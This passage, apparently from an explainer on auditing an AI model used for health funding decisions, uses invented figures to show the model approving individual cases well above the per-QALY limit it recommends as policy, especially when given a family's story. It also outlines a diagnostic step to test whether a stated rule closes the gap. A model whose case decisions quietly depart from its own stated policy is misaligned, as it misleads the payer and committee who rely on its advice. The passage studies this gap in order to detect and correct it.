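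Suppose, using invented figures, that the model recommends funding up to £35,000 per QALY as a policy, but approves individual requests up to £38,500 when given only the medical facts and up to £52,500 when also given the family's story. Dividing each of the higher limits by £35,000 gives the weight the model is in effect using for one patient, which is 1.1 with the medical facts alone and 1.5 with the story. The payer would be applying this weight as a fixed premium that nobody had chosen. In the £100,000 example, a weight of 1.1 would change nothing, but a weight of 1.5 would move the entire budget to rescue.

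The fifth step would help the payer decide what to do about the gap. If the gap disappears when the prompt includes the model's own advice, the payer can solve the problem by putting its rule in every request. If the gap remains, the story is outweighing a rule in the prompt, and the payer needs to retrain the model or withhold the story from it. However, if the model's advice to the committee in step 1 included exceptions for dying patients, the gap may simply reflect that policy, and the committee would have to decide whether it wanted it.
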